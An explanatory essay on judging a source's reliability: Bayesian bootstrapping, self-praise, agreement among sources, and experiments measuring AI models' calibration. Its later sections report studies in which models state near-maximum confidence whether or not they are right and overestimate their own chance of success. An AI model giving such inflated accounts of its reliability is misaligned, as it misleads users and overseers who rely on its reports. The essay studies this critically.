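Suppose the source with an expected reliability of ¾ makes a claim that had a 1 in 10 chance of being true. The listener's credence in the claim should rise to ¼, which is still well short of belief. She should also trust the source less. A perfect source would make this claim one time in ten and a guessing source half the time, so the probability that her source is perfect falls from ½ to 1/6.

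Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, state that a source's estimated reliability rises when it makes a claim the listener already thought more likely than not, and falls when the listener thought the claim less likely than not. They found that people revise their opinions of a source in this way without being prompted. In one of their scenarios, a nurse recommends either plenty to drink or Valium for a severe cough. Trusting the nurse less after he recommends Valium is not circular, because the evidence against him comes from what the listener already knew about coughs. But when the listener has no prior opinion, an answer gives her no evidence about the source's reliability. Roxanne is in this situation each time she reads her gauge.

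### Bootstrapping without belief

Barnett's rule that credence should equal expected reliability is stricter than a ban on believing unverified sources. He needs the stricter rule because people can bootstrap without believing anything the ban forbids.

His first example is Alice, who knows that an islander is either a knight, who is always right, or a knave, who is always wrong, but has no idea which. He tells her that it will rain, and she becomes slightly more confident than not that it will. She must then be slightly more confident than not that he is a knight, although she has no evidence of that. Alice never goes as far as believing him, so a ban on belief wouldn't rule out her response. The stricter rule does, because his expected reliability is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½, so her credence in rain should have stayed at ½.

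In the second example, Charles knows that his barometer is equally likely to be 95% or 100% reliable. Its expected reliability is 97.5%, so he may well be justified in believing its readings. But he becomes certain of each one, and after a hundred days he concludes from its perfect record that the barometer is perfect. This would be a good argument if he had checked the readings some other way, since a 95% reliable barometer has only about a 0.6% chance of being right a hundred times in a row. Charles instead counted every reading as correct because he rounded 97.5% up to 100% each day.

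The same arithmetic applies to the source that is either perfect or guessing. Over a long series of questions, it will get either all of them right or about half. A listener who gives each answer a credence of 0.9 is committed to an 80% chance that the source is perfect, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ = 0.9. She started at 50% and has learned nothing that justifies the increase.

### What a source's praise of itself is worth

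These rules cover a gauge's reading of fuel or an islander's report of rain. When a source describes its own reliability, its word can be worth a different amount, even if it is just as reliable on that subject as on any other.

In Barnett's example, Carol visits an island of knights and fools, where islanders A and B are each equally likely to be either. She asks A whether B is a knight, and then whether A himself is one, and he says yes both times. His answer about B deserves a credence of ¾, but his answer about himself deserves only 2/3. The two answers seem equally credible because a knight would be right about both and a fool would have an even chance on each.

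Counting people makes this easier to see. Imagine 200 islanders, half of them knights, who each answer one question about another islander and one about themselves. Half of the islanders they are asked about are knights too. On average, the answers come out as follows:

| Answer | About another islander | About himself |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Knight", and true | 75 | 100 |
| "Knight", but false | 25 | 50 |
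| "Fool", and true | 75 | 50 |
| "Fool", but false | 25 | 0 |

Of the 100 islanders who call someone else a knight, 75 are right (3/4), compared with 100 of the 150 who call themselves knights (2/3). There are 50 mistakes in each column, but a fool who is wrong about someone else may overrate a fool or underrate a knight, whereas a fool who is wrong about himself can only overrate himself. Barnett calls this selection bias. It arises even if no one is vain, and vain fools would make it worse.

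The bottom half of the table covers claims that someone is a fool. Knights never make mistakes, so only fools say "I am a fool". If A had said it, Carol could have been certain that it was true, but if he had said that B was a fool, she should have given that a probability of only ¾. If knights were right only 95% of the time, 5% of them would wrongly call themselves fools, and there would be a 1 in 11 chance that an islander who said "I am a fool" was a knight.

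Carol's credence that A is a knight rises from ½ to 2/3. We can measure how much an answer is worth by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the answer is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A knight is certain to call himself a knight and a fool has a ½ chance of doing so, so the ratio is 2. Multiplying Carol's starting odds of 1 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 2 to 1, a credence of 2/3. A ratio of 1 would leave her odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 would lower them.

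As Barnett notes, self-verification can therefore provide some evidence, which bootstrapping never can, because the islander might have said no.

### When self-praise is worth less than other testimony

Whether self-praise is worth less than other testimony depends on how good the source probably was to begin with, although Carol's case suggests that it is always worth less. Barnett gives a general rule for this and leaves the proof to the reader, but the rule as printed is the wrong way round, so it is worth deriving.

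Suppose the source's reliability is either r or some lower value, r − x. Let q be the listener's credence that it is r. The source now asserts that its reliability is r. If that is true, the chance of its saying so is r. If the true figure is r − x, the chance of its falsely claiming r is 1 − (r − x). The likelihood ratio of the self-praise is therefore

r / (1 − r + x).

Compare this with the source's claim about an unrelated matter that the listener also considered true with probability q. The likelihood ratio of that claim is

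ER / (1 − ER).

Both statements start from the same probability, so the one with the smaller ratio ends up less credible. Self-praise is worth less when

r / (1 − r + x) < ER / (1 − ER).

Multiplying out and cancelling turns this into ER > r / (1 + x). Expected reliability here is qr + (1 − q)(r − x), and putting that in gives the condition in terms of the starting credence:

q > (1 + x − r) / (1 + x).

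For a source that is either 100% or 50% reliable, r is 1 and x is ½, so the threshold for q is 1/3, which corresponds to an expected reliability of 2/3. The next table gives both credences for several starting points.

| Starting credence that the source is perfect | Expected reliability | Credence after "I am perfect" | Credence after a claim on an equally probable matter |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
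| 10% | 55% | 18% | 12% |
| 33⅓% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| 66⅔% | 83% | 80% | 91% |
| 80% | 90% | 89% | 97% |

Barnett's online draft and his 2014 published article both have "less than" where the condition should have "greater than". In both, he also states that self-praise becomes the more credible kind of testimony once expected reliability passes 5/6. The fourth row of the table shows that self-praise is still much less credible at 5/6, and it remains less credible as expected reliability rises further. Barnett's own figures for Carol, who starts at 50%, also contradict the printed inequality. The mistake doesn't affect his main point, which is that selection bias can work in either direction and isn't a sign of vicious circularity.

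A source's praise of itself is stronger evidence than its claims on other subjects only when the source is probably poor. If its expected reliability is 55%, its word on an unrelated matter has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. "I am perfect" has a ratio of 2 however doubtful the listener was, because the ratio compares how likely a perfect source and a guesser are to say it. The advantage isn't much use in practice. In the first row, the claim raises the listener's probability that the source is perfect from 10% to 18%, so she still has good reason to think it is a guesser.

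### Sources that may be systematically wrong

Carol's island has no knaves, but Raymond's does. Suppose Raymond thinks it equally likely that his islander is a knight, a fool or a knave, so that the man's reliability is 100%, 50% or 0%, with a chance of 1/3 each. Raymond asks whether he is a knight. A knight or a knave is certain to say yes, and a fool has an even chance of saying it. After a yes, the three chances stand in the proportion 1 to ½ to 1, so that:

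- the chance that he is a knight rises from 1/3 to 0.4;
- the chance that he is a fool falls from 1/3 to 0.2;
- the chance that he is a knave rises from 1/3 to 0.4.

The man's expected reliability is now 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × ½ + 0.4 × 0 = ½, the same as before. Raymond can now be more confident that the man isn't a fool. But if Raymond next asks him which road leads to the harbour, he should give the reply a credence of ½, just as if he had never asked the first question.

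Barnett generalises this to any case in which the possible reliabilities are balanced around 50%, so that 80%, for example, is as likely as 20%. Almost nothing favourable that such a source says about itself will raise its expected reliability. The exceptions are contrived. Suppose the possibilities are 100%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0%, all equally likely, and the source says that its reliability is one of 100%, 80% or 0%. Its expected reliability then rises from 50% to about 63%, because the statement would be true of a source that is always wrong, so such a source could not have made it.

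Most real sources aren't balanced in this way, because people rarely have reason to think a stranger is as likely to be always wrong as always right. If Raymond gave knights and fools a 45% chance each and knaves 10%, the same yes would raise expected reliability from about 68% to 73%. The balanced case matters when someone has specific grounds to suspect systematic error, as Descartes did about his own reason. A source that is always wrong is also useful to anyone who knows this, because she can believe the opposite of whatever it says.

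It is hard to find out how reliable a source is from its own reports. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, simulated listeners who hear ten reports from one source about the same claim. Each listener started with no opinion about the claim and a trust of about two-thirds in the source, and revised both after each report using one of two standard models of testimony. Neither kind of listener successfully handled a source that was usually wrong, and both did little better than a listener that never changed its trust. They could judge a report only by whether it fitted their existing opinion, which came from the same source's earlier reports, so a consistent liar looked to them like a consistent truth-teller. Telling the listeners in advance how often such claims are true helped those using one of the two models, but only in some circumstances.

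### Ten matches on a fuel gauge

The likelihood ratio also measures the difference between Roxanne's record and a real test. Suppose her gauge has five positions (empty, ¼, ½, ¾ and full) and either is always right or shows a random position. Each day for ten days, she writes down the gauge's reading and then checks the tank with an accurate dipstick, and the two match every time.

A perfect gauge was certain to produce ten matches, and a random one had only a (1/5)¹⁰ chance. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. Even if Roxanne had initially given the gauge only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being perfect, the odds in its favour would now be nearly 10,000 to 1.

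In Vogel's story, she has no dipstick and in effect checks the gauge against itself. A perfect gauge and a random one are both certain to produce ten matches this way, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 = 1, and it would still be 1 after ten thousand days. This ratio expresses in numbers what Titelbaum calls a no-lose investigation. Her notebook could be identical to one kept with a dipstick, with ten readings and ten ticks, but the dipstick record would multiply the odds that the gauge is perfect rather than random by nearly ten million, while hers would leave them unchanged.

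The dipstick doesn't have to be perfect. If it were wrong one day in ten, for reasons unconnected with the gauge, a perfect gauge would match it nine days in ten and a random gauge one day in five. Ten matches would then have a ratio of (0.9 ÷ 0.2)¹⁰, or about 3.4 million. It matters far more that the check doesn't depend on the gauge. If Roxanne found the dipstick hard to read and just wrote down the gauge's reading on a random half of days, a random gauge would match 60% of the time, because it would always match when she copied and would match one time in five when she didn't. The ratio for ten matches would fall to about 165, which is still respectable evidence but far weaker than the unreliable dipstick gave.

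Merdes and colleagues draw a similar distinction between estimating a source's reliability from known outcomes and estimating it from how well the source's reports fit the listener's own uncertain beliefs. Their example of the first is a pregnancy test, because researchers can check its results once it becomes clear who was pregnant.

### A source that always gives the same answer

Carol got some evidence from A's self-praise because half of the fools on her island admit to being fools. The less often unreliable sources make that admission, the weaker the evidence self-praise provides. In one of the models that Merdes and colleagues examine, *a* is the chance that an unreliable source answers yes. If a reliable source always says yes to "Are you reliable?", the likelihood ratio of a yes is 1/*a*. A listener who starts from even odds should then be 67% confident that the source is reliable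 when *a* is 0.5, but only 53% confident when *a* is 0.9, and should stay at 50% when *a* is 1.

That last case applies to an AI model whose developers have trained it to call itself reliable whether or not it is. Good and bad models trained this way all make the same claim, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as with the gauge that Roxanne checks against itself. A user who hears the claim should become neither more nor less confident in the model. She may know from independent tests that it is excellent, but its assurance adds nothing to that evidence.

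Developers can unintentionally train a model to be overconfident if whatever rates its answers gives higher scores to confident ones. The rater is often a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people would probably like them. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which reward models scored the same answer with a high stated confidence and with a low one. All the reward models tested tended to score the high-confidence version higher.

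According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct. Yet simple classifiers reading these models' internal activity can partly separate right answers from wrong ones on the same questions, so the models contain information about correctness that their stated confidence doesn't reflect.

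Larger models have this problem too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on judging an author's age. DeepSeek V4's stated confidence averaged 88 out of 100 and hardly varied between questions, so it barely indicated which answers were right. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, stated confidence tended to be higher when the answer was wrong, so their high confidence on this task was slight evidence against the answer.

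Statements about inner states can have the same defect. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, studied two families of openly available models and found that their trained self-descriptions varied with how the question was asked but showed no sign of depending on the state they described. Even a sincere-sounding report has a likelihood ratio of 1 if it is equally probable whether or not the state is present.

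A ratio of 1 can change. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that a model whose confidence is uninformative under one method of asking may give a useful signal under a richer one. Testers therefore have to measure the ratio for a particular model, task and way of asking, using questions whose answers they already know.

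## What agreement can show without an answer key

Often nobody has an answer key to check a model against. A law firm that wants a model to find the risky clauses in 10,000 contracts, for example, has no list of those clauses. People often look for agreement instead. They ask one model the same question several times, or ask several models, and trust the answers that keep coming up. Similarly, Roxanne would learn very little by tapping her gauge and reading it again, but if she fitted two more gauges, she could, under the right conditions, work out how accurate each of the three is without opening the tank.

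### Asking one source again

A gauge that reads "½" ten times in a minute may be working, or it may be stuck. Repeated readings expose errors that vary between readings, but not an error that stays the same. Agreement among repeated answers therefore measures stability. It is evidence of accuracy only if the source's wrong answers tend to be less stable than its right ones. To find out whether they are, someone has to compare the stable answers with the truth, because more repetitions can't show it.

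A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A model trained on thousands of documents that state a fact will probably repeat it nearly every time, whereas a model that is guessing may give a different answer each time. A simple measure of a model's self-consistency is the share of its answers to a question that match its most common answer.

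Semantic entropy is a related measure for answers in free text, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes the procedure. A program samples several answers and puts two in the same group if a language model judges that each implies the other. It then calculates

SE = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of answers in a group and the sum runs over all the groups. The result is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers scatter. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a very small model answered "D" to a four-option question, and its internal probabilities put almost no weight on any other answer. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, which is as scattered as five answers to such a question can be. The right answer was B.

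Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people, wording each request in 32 slightly different ways. GPT-4 gave the right date 54.4% of the time overall, but 90.8% of the time for people about whom all 32 answers matched. Falcon-7B, a much weaker model, gave 32 matching answers for 20 people and was right about only one of them (5%). Nobody could have told from the matching answers alone which model was usually right when its answers agreed.

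Self-consistency is less informative on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, with 50 samples per question. More consistent answers were more often right, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would be perfect. On the science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but no less accurate, so its consistency was a better guide to whether it was right. Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of Claude models.

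Some of this agreement didn't depend on the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the order of the four options, GPT-4.1 mini's majority choice kept the same content on only 35% of the questions. A model that tends to choose option C regardless of its content will give consistent answers as long as the order stays the same. It therefore helps to vary the question as well as repeat it, but a model can still be consistently wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, reworded, reordered and translated finance questions for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Of the wrong answers, 60% still scored at least 0.8 on a consistency scale from 0 to 1.

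By their counts, about 93% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones were highly consistent. High consistency was therefore only weak evidence that an answer was right, since it was only about 1.5 times as likely for a right answer as for a wrong one. Low consistency was a fairly good warning, since it was more than five times as likely for a wrong answer. Keeping only the consistent answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, which is useful but far from enough to verify each answer.

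Semantic entropy has the same weakness. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that varied between samples from errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. It then measured how often semantic entropy rated a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, where 50% is chance. The rate was 82% to 92% for the varying errors and 36% to 54% for the repeated ones. The low rate on repeated errors is nearly automatic, because the study selected them for their consistency. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones but about as many repeated errors. If this trend continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of the remaining errors.

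Common misconceptions are a natural source of such errors, because a model can learn them from thousands of documents just as it learns facts. On a set of questions about misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* found that semantic entropy scored only 58% on the same scale. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, who described the method in *Nature* in 2024, were trying to detect answers that a model invents arbitrarily, and they treated confidently wrong answers as a separate problem, as *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) notes.

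### Three sources with independent errors

We can learn more from sources that make different mistakes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records in which several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their method starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and estimates each observer's error rates against them. It then revises the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

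This looks suspiciously like Roxanne's notebook, since the observers supply the answers that they are then marked against. A simple case shows why it can nevertheless work. Suppose three sources, A, B and C, answer a long list of yes/no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Their accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, each is as accurate on the yes questions as on the no questions, and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong:

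| Pair | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| A and C | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| B and C | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.62 |

Someone without the answer key sees only the last column. To work backwards from it, write each accuracy as (1 + *a*)/2, so that *a* is 1 for a perfect source, 0 for a guesser and −1 for a source that is always wrong. The agreement between two sources is then

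(1 + the product of their two *a*'s)/2.

Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the three products: 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Multiplying the two products that involve A, and dividing by the one that doesn't, leaves the square of A's value:

0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So A's value is 0.8. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, and the accuracies of A, B and C are therefore 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

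Roxanne's record had to show a match every day, but these agreement rates could have come out differently. If all three sources had been guessing, each pair would have agreed on about half the questions. Two sources aren't enough to work out how accurate each one is, because they give only one product. An agreement rate of 0.74 fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but it also fits 0.98 and 0.75.

Two sources can be enough if there are two groups of questions. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, showed how to estimate the error rates of two medical tests by giving both to people from two populations with different rates of the disease. The frequencies of the four possible pairs of results must add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent figures. Together, the two populations supply six known figures for six unknowns: how often each test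 misses the disease, how often each gives a false alarm, and how common the disease is in each population. Here too, the errors of the two tests have to be independent among the sick and among the healthy.

### Reversed answers and shared errors

The square root of 0.64 can also be −0.8, in which case all three values are negative and the accuracies are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The products and agreement rates are the same, because three sources that are usually wrong about yes/no questions agree on the wrong answers just as often as three good sources agree on the right ones. It is therefore impossible to tell from the answers alone which trio gave them.

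But because the agreement rates have narrowed A's accuracy to either 0.9 or 0.1, very little outside knowledge is needed to settle which is right. If someone checks one of A's answers and it is correct, the likelihood ratio in favour of 0.9 over 0.1 is 9, and after two correct answers it is 81.

With three or more options, the answers can even show whether the sources are good or bad. Suppose there are three options and wrong answers fall evenly on the two wrong ones. Any two sources will agree half the time if each is right two-thirds of the time, and also if each is always wrong. But three sources will all agree on about 31% of questions in the first case and 25% in the second. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, prove a general result of this kind for three or more options. The method can still fail on real data. When they used one answer from each of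 nine small models, a reversed solution that rated the best models as the worst fitted the data better than the sensible one, though it got only about 9% of the questions right.

Shared errors do more damage. Suppose A, B and C behave as before on 80% of the questions, but on the other 20% all three repeat mistakes from the same textbook. Their true accuracies fall to 72%, 64% and 56%. Their agreement rates rise to 0.792, 0.728 and 0.696, so the calculation now estimates their accuracies at 91%, 85% and 78%, higher than before even though the sources have become less accurate. The agreement rates would have been the same if the textbook had been right about those questions, but the true accuracies would have been 92%, 84% and 76%.

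All three agreement rates are needed to calculate the three accuracies, so none is left to test the assumption that the sources are independent. With a fourth source, there would be six rates for four unknown accuracies, and a mismatch among the rates might expose the dependence. The mismatch still wouldn't show whether the textbook was right.

Two sources can also be wrong on the same questions without sharing a textbook. Suppose each is right on 90% of the yes questions and 50% of the no questions, or 70% overall, and their errors are independent within each type. Both will be wrong on 13% of the questions, because most of their errors are on the no questions. Multiplying their overall error rates would give only 9%. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, found that a published method for estimating accuracy from agreement multiplied overall error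 rates in this way.

Language models do share errors, and the results are much as the textbook example would suggest. Rozza and colleagues tried two methods from *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) that estimate models' accuracies from their answers alone. The estimates ranked the nine models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but they were too high for every model, by an average of 10 percentage points with one method and 14 with the other. Rozza and colleagues' own method weighted each model's vote based on the models' answers. The weighted vote was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 63.0% for a simple majority vote and 76.2% for weights based on known answers, but its average confidence was 99.1%. Agreement therefore helped identify the more accurate models but gave poor estimates of how accurate they were.

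### Witnesses who tell the same story

Philosophers have argued over the same question about witnesses. The philosopher C. I. Lewis observed in 1946 that when several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story becomes highly probable, because their agreement would be hard to explain if the story were false. Laurence BonJour later used this idea to defend coherentism, arguing that enough agreement could justify belief in the reports even if no witness deserved any trust beforehand.

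Probability theory supports Lewis but not BonJour, because agreement can increase credibility that witnesses already have but can't create it. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each of two witnesses is equally likely to know who did it or to name a suspect at random. After one witness names the butler, the probability that he did it is 55%. If the other independently names him too, it rises to 93%, and the probability that either particular witness knows the answer rises from 50% to 85%. Their agreement is evidence of reliability because they could have named different people. But if the witnesses are known to be guessing, the probability that the butler did it stays at 10% however many of them name him. If the second witness merely repeats what the first one said, that probability stays at 55%.

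A harder question is whether, with credible and independent witnesses, a more coherent set of reports is always more probable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), proved that no measure of coherence can guarantee this, even when other things are equal. The reason can be seen in two sets of three reports, each with a 10% chance beforehand of being entirely true. In set X, if the reports aren't all true, exactly two of them are false. In set Y, there is a 20% chance that exactly one is false and a 70% chance that all three are. Let every witness be *L* times more likely to make a report if it is true than if it is false. The probability that all three reports are true is then:

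| Likelihood ratio of each report (*L*) | Set X | Set Y |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 31% | 35% |
| 10 | 92% | 83% |

Set Y is more probable if the witnesses are weak, but X is more probable if they are strong. How well the reports fit together depends only on their content, so it can't show which set is more probable. Olsson concluded that coherence is not in general a guide to truth. Bovens and Hartmann drew the milder conclusion that coherence can rank two sets only when one is more probable however reliable the witnesses are. On either view, judging how much to believe a coherent story requires information about the witnesses that the story doesn't supply.

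The sentences in a single chatbot's answer also lack independence. The model writes each sentence with the earlier ones as input, so its tenth sentence is like a statement from a witness who has just read the other nine. Contradictions in a long answer still count against it, as they would against Steup's witness, but consistency is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate witnesses.

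### What disagreement proves

Disagreement supports a firmer conclusion than agreement does, without any assumption about independence. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) applies this to models that grade other models. Suppose two judges each mark the same 100 answers right or wrong, and they disagree about 30 of them. Exactly one judge is wrong about each of those 30, so together they made at least 30 mistakes. At least one judge therefore made 15 or more and is at most 85% accurate. If the company requires 90%, it knows without an answer key that at least one judge falls short, though not which one.

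The alarm assumes that every item has a correct grade. It shows only that no possible answer key would let both judges meet the standard, so the questions could be at fault. Human experts agreed with one another only about 80% of the time on the chatbot comparisons used in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025).

Both judges might also score far below the 85% limit, because the mistakes they share don't show up as disagreements. If they agree about all 100 answers, the limit is 100%, and every score from 0 to 100 remains possible.

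## Experiments on models' assessments of their own answers and work

Unlike the law firm with 10,000 contracts, researchers who test AI models often have an answer key, so they can measure how accurate a model's assessments of itself are. The model answers a question and states how likely its answer is to be right. The researchers then check the answer using something other than the model, such as a list of answers the model has never seen, a program that runs its code, or a person who tries to use its work. Roxanne used her gauge both to get the readings and to check them. Here the check is independent of the model, so it can show that the model was wrong, and after enough questions the researchers have a real track record for its self-assessments.

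Such a test works the same way whether "I am 90% sure" reflects something inside the model or only imitates human writing. If the figures prove accurate, people can use them on questions of that kind, just as they can use a thermometer without knowing what liquid is in it.

### Scoring a stated confidence

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are correct. A model that states 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

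The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring forecasts in 1950 that AI researchers now use widely. The Brier score is

(1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the stated probability that answer i is right, and yᵢ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is 0, and lower is better. In the example, each of the 70 right answers costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones costs (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.7 + 24.3 = 25, which makes the score 0.25. The model would have done equally well by stating 50% every time.

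Squaring the errors makes it pay to be honest. If an answer has a probability q of being right, stating p costs on average

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Only the last term depends on the stated probability p, and it is smallest when p equals q. If q is 0.7, a stated probability of 90% gives an expected penalty of 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25, while 70% gives 0.21.

However, a model that states 70% confidence every time doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that any constant confidence equal to overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, yet gives right and wrong answers the same score. Researchers therefore also calculate a ranking score, the measure used above for semantic entropy. It is how often a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one,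 counting ties as half. A score of 50% is no better than chance. The table shows four ways of assessing the same 100 answers, of which 70 are right.

| Stated confidence | Calibrated? | Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 90% on every answer | No | 0.25 | 50% |
| 70% on every answer | Yes | 0.21 | 50% |
| 90% on 50 answers (45 right), 50% on the others (25 right) | Yes | 0.17 | 74% |
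| 100% on the right answers, 0% on the wrong ones | Yes | 0 | 100% |

### Questions with an answer key

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic. They found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. For open-ended questions, they had a model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, with encouraging results. They also trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question before proposing one. These predictions partly generalized to new kinds of task, but were less well calibrated there.

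The best models now do about as well as a person on some tests. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 four-option questions. The questions covered physical puzzles, exact calculations, the wording of well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The first author wrote the questions without AI help and kept them private, so no model could have learned the answer key in training.

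Someone who guesses and states 25% each time would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. A model can get a fair number of answers right and still score this badly, because the scoring rule penalizes confident mistakes so heavily.

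A model can also be well calibrated on easy questions but overconfident on hard ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six models 41 questions about finance and insurance, three times each, and gave them documents to work out the answers from. Given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers, averaging 98.5%, but was right 83% of the time. It got all 24 answers right on the questions meant to need two linked look-ups, so its near-certainty there was justified. It got 14 of 21 right on those meant to need five, which made it at least 23 percentage points overconfident.

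Claude Fable 5 did better on the same questions. Its answers in the 90–100% band had an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. When Sánchez added many irrelevant documents, average confidence in this band fell to 93.5% and accuracy fell to 88.9%. The test was small. Its automatic grader also sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format, such as a date in the wrong style, so the results probably overstate how overconfident the models were.

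An imperfect outside check can be a better guide than the model's own confidence. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) compared the model's stated confidence on 958 answers with the share of its claims that passed an external verifier. On average, stated confidence differed from the actual success rate by about 14 percentage points, while the share of claims that passed differed from it by 9.

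The gap between small models' internal activity and their stated confidence also appears in two families of reasoning models. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a classifier reading their internal activity gave almost exactly the right probabilities, while the models' stated confidence was systematically too high. But such a classifier has to learn from answers already marked right or wrong, so it still needs an answer key.

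### Predicting success before starting

People deciding whether to give a model a task need to estimate its chance of success beforehand. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to succeed at each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. All the models overestimated their success, though most gave somewhat higher probabilities for the tasks they could do.

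The same researchers then tested the effects of overconfidence by offering each model nine jobs in turn, with a dollar for each success and a dollar's penalty for each failure. They chose the jobs so that the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each one, and the model could see how its earlier jobs had turned out. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Every model continued to predict success more than half the time. The models' decisions were mostly sensible given their estimates, so the bad estimates, rather than bad decisions, were the main reason they earned less than they could have.

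Models with better confidence estimates still might not act on them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) let models decline to answer science and mathematics questions and raised the penalty for wrong answers. The models' stated confidence remained about as informative as before, but they failed to use it to decide when to decline.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, tested models' predictions of their own success on longer jobs done by typing commands into a computer, such as configuring a server or repairing a program. GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 15 on a harder set. Two much smaller models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts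 and Qwen failed in all 32. Testing only GLM-5.2 would give someone reason to trust an 88% prediction from GLM-5.2, but not from Qwen.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) set a much harder test in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* In August 2026, they had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, and give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers could score the forecasts without an answer key by using Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

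The researchers removed problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear true-or-false answer, leaving 87. The model solved nine of them, but its average forecast of success was 62%, which would have meant about 54 solutions. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% for every problem. Models also helped to judge whether the statements proved in Lean matched the original conjectures, but a mistake there could only have inflated the number of solutions and so made the model look less overconfident than it was.

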